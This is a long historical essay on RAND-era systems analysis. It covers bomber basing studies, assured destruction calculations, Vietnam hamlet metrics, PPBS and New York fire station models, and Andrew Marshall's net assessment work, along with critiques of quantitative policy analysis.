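The fourth distance made the overseas bases vulnerable to attack. A third of the planned overseas operating bases were within reach of Soviet light bombers, and all were within reach of medium bombers. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. Crews there would seldom have time to get their aircraft off the ground, and the bombers would be exposed again after every mission.

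Wohlstetter and colleagues calculated that an attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States if it came by surprise, but less than 20 percent if the crews had adequate warning. The warning procedures were slow. Officers at the air defense headquarters had to decide that the unknown aircraft on their radar were hostile, and then officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bomber force, had to decide what to do. Wohlstetter and colleagues thought this would take about half an hour during working hours and perhaps an hour or more at night. They proposed letting the radar count of unidentified aircraft trigger an evacuation automatically, even if that meant two or three false alarms a year.

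### What each basing system would cost

The authors compared four main ways of basing the B-47:

- **Overseas operating bases:** the bombers move abroad when war begins and return there after each mission. This was close to the Air Force's plan, but the authors gave the bases stronger defenses.
- **Intermediate operating bases:** the bombers also fight from abroad, but from bases farther from the Soviet Union. One version used only Labrador and Newfoundland, and another used bases in a wide ring around the Soviet Union.
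- **Air refueling:** the bombers fly from the United States and take on all their extra fuel from tankers.
- **Ground refueling:** the bombers fly from the United States, land briefly overseas for fuel, and return home between missions. A small force of tankers helps them reach the most distant targets.

They calculated how much the Air Force would have to spend over three years, given what it already owned, to destroy most of 100 industrial aiming points. This is the fixed-goal method that Hitch and McKean later recommended. In the table, the Soviet Union uses 30 atomic bombs against SAC in the light attack and 120 in the moderate attack. The last column gives the number of extra B-47s the Air Force would need to replace those destroyed on the ground.

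| System | No attack on bases | Light attack | Moderate attack | B-47s to replace ground losses, moderate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground refueling | $11.9 billion | $18.3 billion | $22.3 billion | 395 |
| Overseas operating bases | $16.4 billion | $28.4 billion | $42.5 billion | 1,500 |
| Air refueling | $35.5 billion | $36.0 billion | $41.8 billion | 256 |
| Intermediate bases, wide ring | $24.0 billion | $32.0 billion | $50.2 billion | 980 |
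| Intermediate bases, North America | $44.2 billion | $50.5 billion | $73.6 billion | 720 |

If only range and supply costs are counted, overseas operating bases cost less than half as much as air refueling. Under a moderate attack that advantage disappears, because the Air Force has to buy 1,500 more bombers to make up for those lost on the ground. With 240 Soviet bombs, overseas operating bases and air refueling each cost about $60 billion, twice as much as ground refueling, although that estimate also assumes that Soviet bombers would strike the overseas bases twice for every American mission.

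Ground refueling was the cheapest system both with and without vulnerability to Soviet bombing included. Including vulnerability changed the order of the other systems and increased ground refueling's cost advantage over overseas operating bases from $4.5 billion to about $20 billion.

Intermediate bases were a poor compromise between staying close to the targets and staying away from the enemy. The danger fell sharply only inside the American radar network, where crews could expect enough warning to fly their aircraft away. A base in Labrador was outside that network, so it would still have lost many bombers, and it would also have needed many tankers.

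Ground refueling would work because the bombers would rarely be on a vulnerable base when an attack arrived. Air Force intelligence officers estimated that Soviet aircraft would need at least four and a half hours to find and attack bombers that had landed in Britain, and over fifteen hours for those in Labrador. Under the plan, bombers would stop for two or three hours at the bases nearest the Soviet Union, at irregular times, with dummy aircraft and false deployments to make the Soviets waste bombs. Missions from home would average about 40 hours of flying, so fresh crews would sometimes have to take over at the stops.

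The Soviet Union could also bomb the refueling bases while they were empty. For 60 such bases, half of them with two runways, RAND calculated that an attacker would need about 300 very large bombs to be 80 percent sure of closing 35. The attacker could not then use those bombs to destroy aircraft in the United States.

The study then fixed the budget and compared how many targets each force could destroy. For $40 billion, under a moderate attack, the ground-refueled force destroyed 501 targets, the force using overseas operating bases 165 and the air-refueled force 88. The gap is wider than in the cost comparison because a large raid overwhelms the defenders. The ground-refueled force could send more than 3,000 bombers, while in the other two the money had gone to tankers, defenses and replacements.

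They also asked what would happen if the United States lost all its overseas bases, perhaps because its allies changed sides. The force bought for ground refueling could still destroy 206 targets by sending its bombers on one-way missions, with the crews heading for the nearest neutral country. That was more than twice as many as the air-refueled force could destroy, even though the air-refueled force did not depend on overseas bases.

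### Who supplied the inputs

Wohlstetter had trained as a mathematical logician, and two of his co-authors, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, were economists. They got much of what they needed from other people. J. J. O'Sullivan at RAND supplied construction data and studied how quickly crews could repair a bombed base. M. L. Centers helped work out how to deploy the bombers and which routes they should take through Soviet defenses. RAND's air defense specialists advised on interceptors and radar, and officers from SAC and the Air Staff also helped. Research by the Navy's radiological laboratory indicated how well crews could clean up fallout.

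No one in this group was an expert on the whole problem. The authors combined the pieces by simulating campaigns in which each side attacked the other and adapted to what the other had built. *What is a Systems Approach? (2008)* credits the bomber and air defense projects with adding this "Red Team" element to systems analysis.

The study's weakest input was an intelligence estimate. Nobody in Washington knew how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956 or how many it would aim at SAC, and the agencies were about to overestimate its bomber force. The study therefore compared the options at several levels of attack. Ground refueling was cheapest at every level, so the main recommendation did not depend on the estimate. The choice between overseas operating bases and air refueling did, because overseas bases were better under a light attack but air refueling was very slightly better under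 a moderate one.

Choosing what to hold fixed also took judgment. In most of the campaigns, the only targets were Soviet industrial plants. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* conceded that overseas operating bases had an advantage against a Soviet advance into Europe, when targets would change from day to day, and in a war fought with ordinary explosives, when each bomber would have to fly many missions. It argued that the Air Force could turn refueling bases into operating bases if it needed them. That answer is reasonable, but the study did not test it in as much detail as the attack on industry.

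### How much the Air Force changed

The Air Force was receptive to the study. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, asked RAND to speed up the work. The team finished in 1953, issued a summary that March, and briefed the Air Staff and several commands at length. An Air Staff committee reported on the study in September. The full report did not come out until April 1954. By then the Air Force apparently planned to keep some of its medium bombers at home in wartime and send them through overseas bases to refuel.

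That sequence fits an account of the study as a success, and RAND still gives that account. In *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a 2021 history of RAND's work on air bases, Vick and Ashby list the analysis of bomber basing among RAND's main contributions of the 1950s. They also conclude that RAND sometimes saw threats to air bases well before its sponsors did.

R-266 gives good reasons to doubt that the study caused all of the change. Wohlstetter and colleagues wrote that the Air Force was already modifying its plans because the Soviet nuclear stockpile was growing. The heavy bombers were already supposed to fly from home and stop overseas, much as R-266 recommended for the B-47s. SAC also already had a plan for evacuating its bases, which R-266 recommended improving, and a separate team confirmed the study's findings about bases in the United States. The Air Force might have reached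 a similar system on its own, perhaps later and with more operating bases abroad.

The money saved is even harder to establish. The $20 billion advantage over overseas operating bases is the difference in cost between two simulated campaigns. The Air Force would have needed about 2,800 B-47s to fight the overseas campaign under a moderate attack, but it planned to have 1,600. It could not have saved $20 billion by following RAND's advice, because it was never going to spend that much. With overseas operating bases, its force would have been too weak to do the job after a Soviet attack. That is a serious problem, but avoiding it does not show up as a saving in a budget.

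RAND's next report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), known as R-290, is some of the best evidence on adoption. The Air Force had moved toward the recommended use of overseas bases but had done much less about the weaknesses at home. R-290 found that many SAC units in the United States would still get almost no warning, and it concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent a sizable retaliation.

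### From bombers to missiles

Evacuation had been the main protection for bombers in the United States, but it would not work against missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) expected two and a half to three minutes of warning at best. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 percent of SAC's bombers.

Their solution exploited the poor accuracy of early missiles. Engineers describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles land. If a warhead destroys an aircraft anywhere within its lethal radius, the chance that one missile destroys the aircraft it is aimed at is roughly

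1 − (1/2)^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

A missile with a CEP of three nautical miles (about 18,200 feet) and a half-megaton warhead had a lethal radius of 17,400 feet against a bomber in the open, which gave it about a 47 percent chance of destroying the bomber. An underground shelter costing $567,000 cut the lethal radius to 3,600 feet and the chance to just under 3 percent. The chance depends on the square of the ratio of lethal radius to CEP, so cutting the radius to about a fifth cut the chance to less than a fifteenth.

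By the same formula, a bomber crew that could place a very large bomb within 1,500 feet would probably destroy even the strongest shelter the two considered. SAC therefore needed both shelters against missiles and warning of bomber attacks.

R-290 combined these ideas into about fifty measures, including more radar to the south, faster evacuation, spare airfields and shelters. Together they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. R-290 did not recommend a size for the bomber force, but argued that at every size studied, the Air Force should spend that 5 percent on protecting it. It also criticized official war games in which American bombers survived to strike back, because the organizers had usually assumed that warning would arrive instead of letting the Soviet side try to prevent it.

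The staff tested what the Soviet Union could do and made little attempt to judge how likely it was to attack. They defended this by citing Pearl Harbor. In November 1941 American officers thought a Japanese attack unlikely because the risks to Japan were too great, but Japanese planners, who were debating whether their chances were 60–40 or 40–60, went ahead. The warning is fair, as the Cuba estimate of 1962 later showed, but it gives no idea of the probability of a Soviet attack. A reader of R-290 could easily mistake its calculation of what was possible for a forecast.

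The missile threat arrived later than RAND feared. The staff accepted an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The Soviets had some by then, but far fewer than the 150 in Wohlstetter and Hoffman's calculation. The recommendation still holds up fairly well, because the staff initially asked for less than $60 million to start research, prototypes and other work that would take years. The Air Force would have lost little if the threat came late.

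### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

In 1959 Wohlstetter took the argument to the public in an article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror". The classified R-290 had already argued that a country deters an attack with the force that would survive it. It therefore rejected the common belief that neither side would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter argued that keeping a force that could survive an attack was difficult and expensive, and that a large but unprotected force might tempt the other side to strike first.

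He applied this to a decision to station medium-range missiles in allied countries. The missiles stood in the open at fixed sites close to the Soviet Union, and he doubted they would survive a surprise attack. Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, read the article as an attack on overseas bases in general and defended them in *Air Force* magazine.

*On the Value of Overseas Bases* (Wohlstetter, 1960) reports Smith's argument that the overseas missiles created a dilemma for the Soviet Union. If the Soviets destroyed these missiles first, they would warn the United States. If they tried to hit every base at the same moment, they would have to launch their long-range missiles first, and American radar would detect those in time for the overseas missiles to fire back.

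Wohlstetter checked the second possibility with Smith's own example. A missile from Vladivostok would take about 24 minutes to reach San Francisco on a low path, and radar in Alaska could detect it after 11. To strike Okinawa at the same moment, the Soviet Union would launch a second missile from Vladivostok three minutes after the radar could detect the first. In those three minutes, Americans would have to recognize the attack, decide to respond, send the order, and get a missile to Vladivostok. That missile's flight alone would take longer than three minutes. If the Soviet Union instead timed its missiles to cross all the radar screens at once, the overseas bases would add no warning.

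This resolves the dilemma for a well-coordinated attack. Wohlstetter conceded that a badly coordinated attack, which might start an accidental war, would leave more overseas forces intact and give them a chance to disrupt the next wave. He also insisted that he had never dismissed overseas bases. They were indispensable for limited wars, and most American bombers still needed them for refueling, the use R-266 had recommended.

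Smith and Wohlstetter disagreed most deeply about whether anyone should fire on a radar signal. Smith assumed that the United States would. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, but nobody can reliably recall a missile, so launching one on radar evidence would start a world war over what might be a false alarm. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, had told Congress that he could not see missiles being launched on radar detection alone for the foreseeable future. Missiles held back for better evidence would have to survive the first explosions, so Power wanted hardened launch sites.

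## Whether systems analysis presented judgment as calculation

RAND's economists gained real power in January 1961, when Robert McNamara, previously the president of Ford, became secretary of defense. He put Charles Hitch in charge of the Pentagon's budget, and Hitch assigned systems analysis to Alain Enthoven, a thirty-year-old economist who had joined RAND in 1956. Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968) records that he was an assistant secretary of defense by July 1965.

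Until then each service largely drew up its own budget, one year at a time, under headings such as pay and construction. Nobody had to ask whether the Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's missiles did the same job. Hitch's planning, programming and budgeting system (PPBS) grouped forces from all the services by purpose and projected their costs five years ahead, and Enthoven's office compared the options within each group. In a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Can we do away with judgment/intuition in systems design?* (2020), the Pentagon argued that such choices could no longer be intuitive or depend on experience alone, because there were too many alternatives.

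Systems analysis used simple mathematics. Enthoven remarked that economists learn the theory they need as sophomores but don't believe it until they have a doctorate, according to Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019). The theory was mostly marginal analysis, asking what the next missile would add instead of whether missiles are useful.

In August 1965 President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). The Nixon administration dropped that requirement in June 1971, though the Pentagon kept its own version. By then critics were accusing systems analysts of passing off judgment as calculation. Some said analysts hid their values in the parameters, and others said analysts left out whatever they couldn't count. Critics also complained that the numbers looked more exact than the inputs justified,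 and that a method made for weapons didn't work on social problems. These charges need different evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

### How much destruction is enough

McNamara came to judge the size of the nuclear force by a standard called assured destruction. After absorbing a well-planned surprise attack, the United States had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. By the late 1960s that meant killing 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroying half of the industry. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith printed the supporting calculation in their 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?*:

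| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% |

The second hundred warheads would kill another 15 million people, but between 1,200 and 1,600 warheads, each extra hundred would kill fewer than 2 million. The number of added deaths falls because the largest cities are targeted first. In a secret memorandum to Johnson in December 1964, McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people. The National Security Archive has published the memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*.

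The flattening curve is a good argument against buying enough missiles to deliver 1,600 warheads, but it doesn't show where to stop below 400. Industrial damage levels off after about 200 warheads, while deaths rise more and more slowly with no sharp bend. The population standard is met somewhere between 200 and 300 warheads. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff nevertheless wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver 400 megatons. Giving all three forces that capability was insurance, and the curve doesn't show how much insurance to buy.

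A calculation of deaths also cannot show what would deter Soviet leaders, so the level required for deterrence was a judgment. Even 100 warheads would have killed more people than the Soviet Union lost in the Second World War. But Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Rowen had argued in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) that no fixed number of deaths would be certain to deter Soviet leaders, because leaders in a crisis might expect to lose even more by waiting.

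McNamara didn't hide that the standard was a judgment. He told Johnson that the question of how much destruction was needed "cannot be answered precisely" and that it seemed reasonable to assume about 55 million deaths and the loss of more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. The industrial figure later fell to half of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith called the final standard a judgment reached by the secretary and accepted by the president and Congress. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the figures appeared in McNamara's annual statements to Congress, and people debated them at the time.

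Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, made a more damaging criticism in October 1963, in comments that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. He pointed out that the proposed missile force had stayed about the same for three years while the reason for it kept changing. McNamara justified it in 1961 by the need to attack Soviet forces, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. Kaysen thought the number of missiles might simply be the lowest that the armed services would accept. He expected Enthoven to respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures."

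Kaysen also tested how much the numbers supported the choice of 1,200 Minuteman missiles over 950. Under expected conditions, the larger force would raise the share of Soviets killed from 68 to 71 percent. Under pessimistic assumptions, it would raise the share killed from 25 to 30 percent and industrial damage from 45 to 51 percent. The extra missiles would have been justified if the standard was destroying half of Soviet industry, but not if it was 45 percent.

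The pessimistic case required six things to go badly at once. Kaysen calculated that even if each had a 50 percent chance, all six would happen only once in 64 times. His calculation assumed that the six were independent. American planners who were too optimistic about the reliability of their missiles might also have been too optimistic about how many would survive an attack, so the risk could have been higher. But Kaysen was right that the choice depended on how much to pay for insurance against an unlikely case.

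William Kaufmann, a RAND strategist who advised McNamara, said in 1996 that assured destruction was mainly a device "to try to fend off the Air Force". General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had objected in his 1961 *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* that McNamara's cuts to the services' proposals were unjustified. McNamara needed a reason to refuse such proposals, and a flattening curve was a better one than a political bargain. If Kaysen and Kaufmann were right, McNamara was open about the value judgment but not about why he chose that size of force.

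### Counting hamlets in Vietnam

The war in Vietnam had no front line that officials could follow on a map, so they counted enemy dead, defections and captured weapons. Edward Quade described these counts as an "avalanche of statistical measures", all more or less unsatisfactory, in the chapter on pitfalls he wrote for his book with Boucher.

The most ambitious attempt was the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967. Every month American advisers graded about 12,000 rural settlements from A to E on 18 indicators, half about security and half about political and economic development. A computer averaged the grades, and officials reported what share of South Vietnam's people lived in places rated A, B or C, which counted as relatively secure.

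The average could hide poor security, which officials most needed to know about. Suppose A is worth 5 points and E is worth 1. A hamlet that guerrillas enter every night might get a D on each security indicator, but a B on each development indicator because it has a new school and clinic. Its average is 3, or C, so everyone in it counts as relatively secure.

At the end of 1967 the official figure was about two-thirds of the population. A month later, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns. The advisers' grades gave little indication of whether people who saw guerrillas moving toward a city would warn the government. Many advisers spoke no Vietnamese and could visit only some of their hamlets, so they were poorly placed to find out.

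By the early 1970s the reported figure for secure hamlets was above 90 percent. That may have been roughly accurate, since the guerrillas had suffered heavy losses. But in 1975 South Vietnam fell to a conventional invasion by the North Vietnamese army, which the hamlet survey was never designed to predict.

Enthoven and Smith replied that the Vietnam War had suffered from too little systems analysis, because their office had no major part in planning it. When the office examined combat reports, it found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by fighting less. Sending more American troops would therefore not achieve the aim of the American strategy, which was to kill soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. This is a good answer to the claim that counting misled Washington, because a better analysis of the same kind of data exposed a flaw in the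 strategy. But Washington also needed to know how long North Vietnam's leaders would accept their losses, and it could not learn that by counting.

Quade conceded that analysis can never cover every relevant consideration. His examples were a weapon's flexibility and its effects on national prestige and domestic politics, and he wanted decision-makers to weigh such factors themselves. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when they have to weigh an adviser's impression against a monthly figure.

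Analysts also leave out things they could easily count. In a 1957 RAND paper on common pitfalls, Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann blamed the worst miscalculations on the "party line", the beliefs that every organization cherishes. Quade's example was the danger to bombers on the ground. In 1949 the Navy attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber with every argument it could think of, including the immorality of strategic bombing, but never asked whether the planes would survive a Soviet strike on their bases. In 1952 RAND ignored the same question when it compared bombers with missiles, and nobody who heard the briefings objected. Wohlstetter's team later calculated the danger with ordinary methods, so the earlier studies could have measured it too.

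### Exact answers from rough inputs

Quade had worked on an early RAND bomber study that compared thousands of possible designs. The analysts were surprised to find that the number of engines greatly affected a bomber's survival, so they asked the designers what it would cost to add more. The designers had never specified a number. The data collectors had counted the engines in a set of drawings, and the artist had drawn as many as looked right for the size and shape of the wing.

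Another analyst used one of RAND's models to recommend sending 750 to 900 bombers to each target in turn, instead of three to five. In the model, defenders spread their fire evenly over all the attackers, so no bomber in a large enough formation would be hit often enough to crash. That assumption was acceptable for a few planes but absurd for hundreds, yet the model's results were equally definite in both cases.

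Quade thought cost estimates were more reliable than estimates of what a weapon would achieve, but they could also be badly wrong. McNamara expected to save about $1 billion by having the Air Force and Navy share one new fighter, the F-111. The cost of each aircraft rose far above the forecast, the Navy's version became too heavy for its carriers, and Congress stopped funding that version in 1968. McNamara had rejected both manufacturers' cost figures as too low, but government auditors found no independent cost study behind his decision, so the problem in this case was that he relied on judgment without enough calculation.

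As a safeguard, Enthoven recommended carrying a best guess, an optimistic value and a pessimistic value through the calculation. In a RAND text quoted in Isegoria's *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but "obvious" things* (2017), Kahn and Mann wanted analysts to go further and show that their preferred system would win under any reasonable assumptions. The strictest way is to choose assumptions that hurt the favored option, because if it still wins, critics gain nothing by disputing them.

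The 1964 memorandum shows how such a test could work. The Air Force wanted a new bomber, and McNamara doubted that it was worth the money. His staff calculated what each of four systems would cost over five years to threaten 150 Soviet cities with a quarter of the country's population and two-thirds of its industry:

| System used alone | Existing Soviet defenses | Improved Soviet defenses |
|---|---|---|
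| Minuteman missiles | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Polaris submarine missiles | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| B-52 bombers with a new missile | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| New bomber | $6.0–7.2 billion | $16–18 billion |

Even by the Air Force's own lower figures, the new bomber was the most expensive system in both columns, so that conclusion held whichever cost estimate one believed. The choice between the B-52 and Minuteman was less secure, because which one was cheaper depended on what defenses the Soviets would build.

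The test could still have been harder on missiles. In the second column, the bombers faced defenses as good as those the US Army hoped to build, while the missiles faced antimissile defenses around only 15 cities, along with a Soviet attack on the Minuteman silos. The costs of the three older systems also excluded money the government had already spent. That was correct for a decision in 1964, but it gave existing weapons an advantage that would shrink as they wore out.

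A range of values helps only if analysts know which inputs are doubtful. No one would have varied the number of engines without first suspecting the drawings. The predicted deaths from a nuclear attack also depend heavily on the model used. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* calculates the effects of the same 150 warheads on Russian cities in three ways. The attack would kill about 9 million people if everyone were in reinforced concrete buildings, about 32 million under a standard blast model, and about 56 million under a model that included huge fires. These figures are for a later Russia and different warheads, so they don't correct McNamara's table, but they show that stating such deaths to the nearest million means little.

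McNamara warned Johnson at length about technical, operational and strategic uncertainty, and wrote that "no mechanical rule can substitute" for judgment about how far to insure against it. His table of Soviet deaths had separate figures for the Soviets' existing fallout protection and for a new nationwide shelter program. But in each case it gave a single death toll for each number of warheads, with no range for the other uncertainties. He could have printed a range beside each figure without changing the method.

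### Social programs and fire stations

In 1964 and 1965 California hired aerospace companies to study crime, waste, transportation and the state's handling of information. Ida Hoos, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined such work in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972) and argued that engineers were treating society like a machine whose parts, limits and purpose someone had already specified. An aircraft designer can find out how a wing behaves and knows what it is for, but people disagree about what a prison or a welfare office is for, and its records may be misleading. Arrest figures, for example, depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes.

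RAND's economists had made some of the same points about military problems, where objectives were also disputed, so Hoos's criticism applies beyond civilian work. But it is stronger for civilian work. Enthoven could ask McNamara to choose between two measures of destruction, but nobody has the authority to make such a choice for everyone affected by a welfare program. An analyst who picks a single measure for that program has taken a side in a political argument.

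Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist also at Berkeley, favored policy analysis but thought PPBS was bad for it. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969), he argued that the Pentagon had started with unusual advantages, including years of work at RAND, a group of talented analysts and a secretary who wanted their advice. Johnson ordered agencies without those advantages to adopt PPBS at once. They had to sort everything they did into programs with stated objectives, and the sorting and paperwork took up effort that could have gone into studying a few important choices.

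Sorting programs by purpose was often arbitrary. School lunches feed children, help them learn and support farmers, but a budget has to list them under one purpose. The failure of PPBS in civilian agencies is therefore good evidence against requiring a comprehensive system everywhere, but much weaker evidence against analyzing one program at a time. Several departments kept their analysts after 1971.

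New York's fire stations look like an ideal subject for systems analysis, because fire companies have locations, travel times and workloads that anyone can measure. From the late 1960s, analysts at the New York City-Rand Institute, a joint venture of RAND and the city, built models to help decide where the companies should be. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum found that the average distance to a fire is roughly

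k × √(area / number of available companies)

where k is a constant that depends on the layout of the streets and stations. If a district has 16 companies and all are free, closing 4 raises the average distance by about 15 percent (√(16/12) = 1.15). But if 8 are usually out fighting fires, closing 4 cuts the number available from 8 to 4 and raises the distance by about 41 percent. The same closures do much more harm where fires are frequent.

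New York City began closing and moving fire companies in 1972, and closed more during its fiscal crisis in 1975. Some closures were in poor neighborhoods that already had many fires. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), argued that the closures helped fires spread and drove large numbers of people from their homes. They blamed models that used travel time as a proxy for fire damage and gave too little weight to how busy the companies were. Joe Flood's *The Fires* (2010) adds that officials dropped some proposed closures in neighborhoods with political influence.

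The models were only partly to blame. Fires had been increasing for years before the closures, landlords were abandoning buildings, and the city was running out of money. Kolesar and Blum's formula also counts only available companies, so the city could have used it to anticipate problems in busy districts. But travel time doesn't measure how much more harm a delay does in a crowded, poorly maintained building, and no formula could stop officials from following the model only where residents were too weak to object. The case suggests that systems analysis isn't always safe, even when a problem looks like engineering.

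### Arguing with an assumption

Enthoven's main defense of systems analysis was that a general's intuition could not replace it. According to a well-known story, he told an Air Force general that the two of them had fought the same number of nuclear wars. Time's *Defense*, a profile of him at 32, quotes his view that there was "no sensible alternative in the nuclear age" to dispassionate analysis. If an analyst assumes that 80 percent of missiles will work, a critic can ask for the test results and redo the calculation with 60 percent, but the critic can only accept or reject a general's claim that experience tells him the force is too small.

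Kaysen's comments show the advantage. He could challenge the choice of 1,200 missiles because McNamara's staff had written down their pessimistic assumptions and what followed from them. Kahn and Mann made a narrower claim than Enthoven. In a passage on the blog Isegoria, they noted that scientists who build models state their assumptions clearly but don't necessarily make better ones.

Stating assumptions is useful only if someone can check them. Quade admitted that a client can't repeat a study, seldom has time to review it closely and must take much of it on faith. Acquisition Talk's *Does acquisition depend too much on assumptions, not enough on accountability?* (2021) objects that the assumptions are often hidden from debate. Kaysen had a security clearance, a doctorate in economics and a job in the White House, and the Air Force could hire its own analysts. Residents of the South Bronx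 had no comparable staff to check how many fire companies a model assumed were available.

Some of the critics' charges therefore hold against the method itself. Calculation can't determine how many deaths are enough to deter an enemy or what a welfare program is for, and a quantitative comparison needs something measurable to stand in for the goal. Better practice can make these limits visible but can't remove them. But the people in charge chose to give death tolls without ranges, rush PPBS into every agency and use the fire models selectively. Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel had seen that danger inside RAND in 1954, when *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* warned that such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed.

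## Net assessment: diagnosis instead of prediction

When Robert McNamara's staff compared a new bomber with missiles in 1964, they worked out what each would cost the United States, but not what the Soviet Union would have to spend on defending against it. Yet a bomber that cost $10 billion more than missiles that could do the same damage might still be the better choice if it led Soviet leaders to spend an extra $20 billion on air defense instead of on their own tanks and missiles.

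Andrew Marshall, an economist who joined RAND in 1949, spent his career studying how rivals' choices burdened each other. In August 1972, while working for Henry Kissinger on the National Security Council staff, he wrote a short paper called "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments". He described a net assessment as a careful comparison of American weapons, forces and policies with those of other countries, including doctrine, training, supply, and how each country designed and bought its equipment. He wrote that a net assessment was "intended to be diagnostic" and would not recommend the size or makeup of forces.

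President Nixon ordered a series of these studies in March 1973 through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973). In *Program for National Net Assessment*, Marshall (1973) advised against negotiating a fixed list of topics with the agencies because it would limit Kissinger's choice. Under the plan described in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, the president or Kissinger would pick the subjects, and usually a single agency would be responsible for each report. This avoided the line-by-line bargaining of an NIE but also removed a check on the author.

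Marshall moved to the Pentagon that fall to run a new Office of Net Assessment and stayed until January 2015. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* describes the job as comparing the standing, trends and prospects of American military power with those of other countries in order to identify future threats and opportunities.

### How a net assessment works

An assessor first chooses a competition narrow enough to study, such as American bombers against Soviet air defenses, and then compares the two sides in the same terms. This comparison is harder than it sounds. In a 1966 RAND paper, Marshall complained that tables listing each side's forces avoid the real problem, because they don't show what one force could do against the other. Early net assessments also struggled to make this comparison. A reader at the Department of Defense (1974) agreed with the message of a draft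 on the naval balance but called its measures "still rather crude" and easy to attack.

The assessor then looks for asymmetries, or lasting differences in how the two sides do things. By the mid-1970s the United States had shut down most of its air defenses at home, while the Soviet Union kept about 2,500 interceptors and 10,000 antiaircraft missile launchers. The difference had persisted for decades, and its causes were unlikely to disappear soon. The Soviet Union had very long borders and a bitter memory of the German surprise attack in 1941, and its air defense force was a separate service with its own budget to protect.

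Assessors also ask how the rival sees the balance, because deterrence depends on the rival's calculations. Kent's office neglected this question before the Cuban missile crisis. Assessors are supposed to report the diagnosis and leave the choice of policy to the secretary of defense.

The table shows how the three kinds of work would approach the same bomber.

| | Typical question | American forces | Result |
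|---|---|---|---|
| NIE | How good will Soviet air defenses be in ten years? | Traditionally left out | A forecast |
| Systems analysis | Which mix of bombers and missiles can destroy the targets at the lowest cost? | Compared with one another | A ranking of options |
| Net assessment | Which side gains from a long contest between bombers and air defenses, and why? | Compared with the rival's forces | A diagnosis |

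NIEs left out American forces partly because the armed services didn't want intelligence officers evaluating them. A reader could therefore learn how many interceptors the Soviets had without learning whether American bombers could get past them.

Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, cites the B-1 bomber as a case where this approach made a difference. A penetrating bomber looked more attractive once officials considered how much the Soviets were spending to stop such aircraft. The argument is sound in principle, but it should count only the extra Soviet spending that the B-1 would cause. The Soviets already had to defend against the B-52, and they might have bought most of the same radars and interceptors anyway. The case also shows how close a diagnosis can come to a recommendation, because an official who hears that bombers make the Soviet Union waste money has more or less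 been told to buy them.

### How much of its output did the Soviet Union spend on defense?

Marshall's longest argument with the CIA was about the Soviet defense burden, the share of the country's output that went to its military. Nobody believed the defense budget Moscow published, so the CIA counted Soviet troops and weapons, worked out what they would cost, and divided the total by its estimate of Soviet gross national product (GNP).

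In the early 1970s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 6 to 8 percent of its GNP on defense. In 1976 it raised the estimate to 11 to 13 percent after receiving new evidence, including the report on the 1970 Soviet budget that Team B also used. The CIA had concluded that Soviet factories were less efficient than it had assumed, so the same weapons took more of the country's resources. By the late 1980s its estimate was 15 to 17 percent.

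Marshall thought even the revised figures were too low, for two reasons. The CIA's total left out some costs of being a military superpower, such as subsidies to allies, civil defense, and factories kept idle for wartime. He also suspected the Soviet economy was much smaller than the CIA believed. By the late 1980s he thought the true burden could be from 20 to more than 30 percent.

Simple arithmetic shows how the two sides could agree on every tank and still be this far apart. The CIA thought Soviet GNP was a little over half of American GNP. If it was 55 percent and the military took 15 percent of it, Soviet defense was worth 0.55 × 0.15, or about 8 percent of American GNP. Now suppose the Soviet economy was really only a third the size of the American one. The same forces would take 8.25 / 33, or 25 percent, of Soviet output. Adding a fifth for the items the CIA left out would raise this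 to 30 percent. (The real calculation was messier, because the CIA worked out the burden in rubles, and Soviet prices bore little relation to American ones.)

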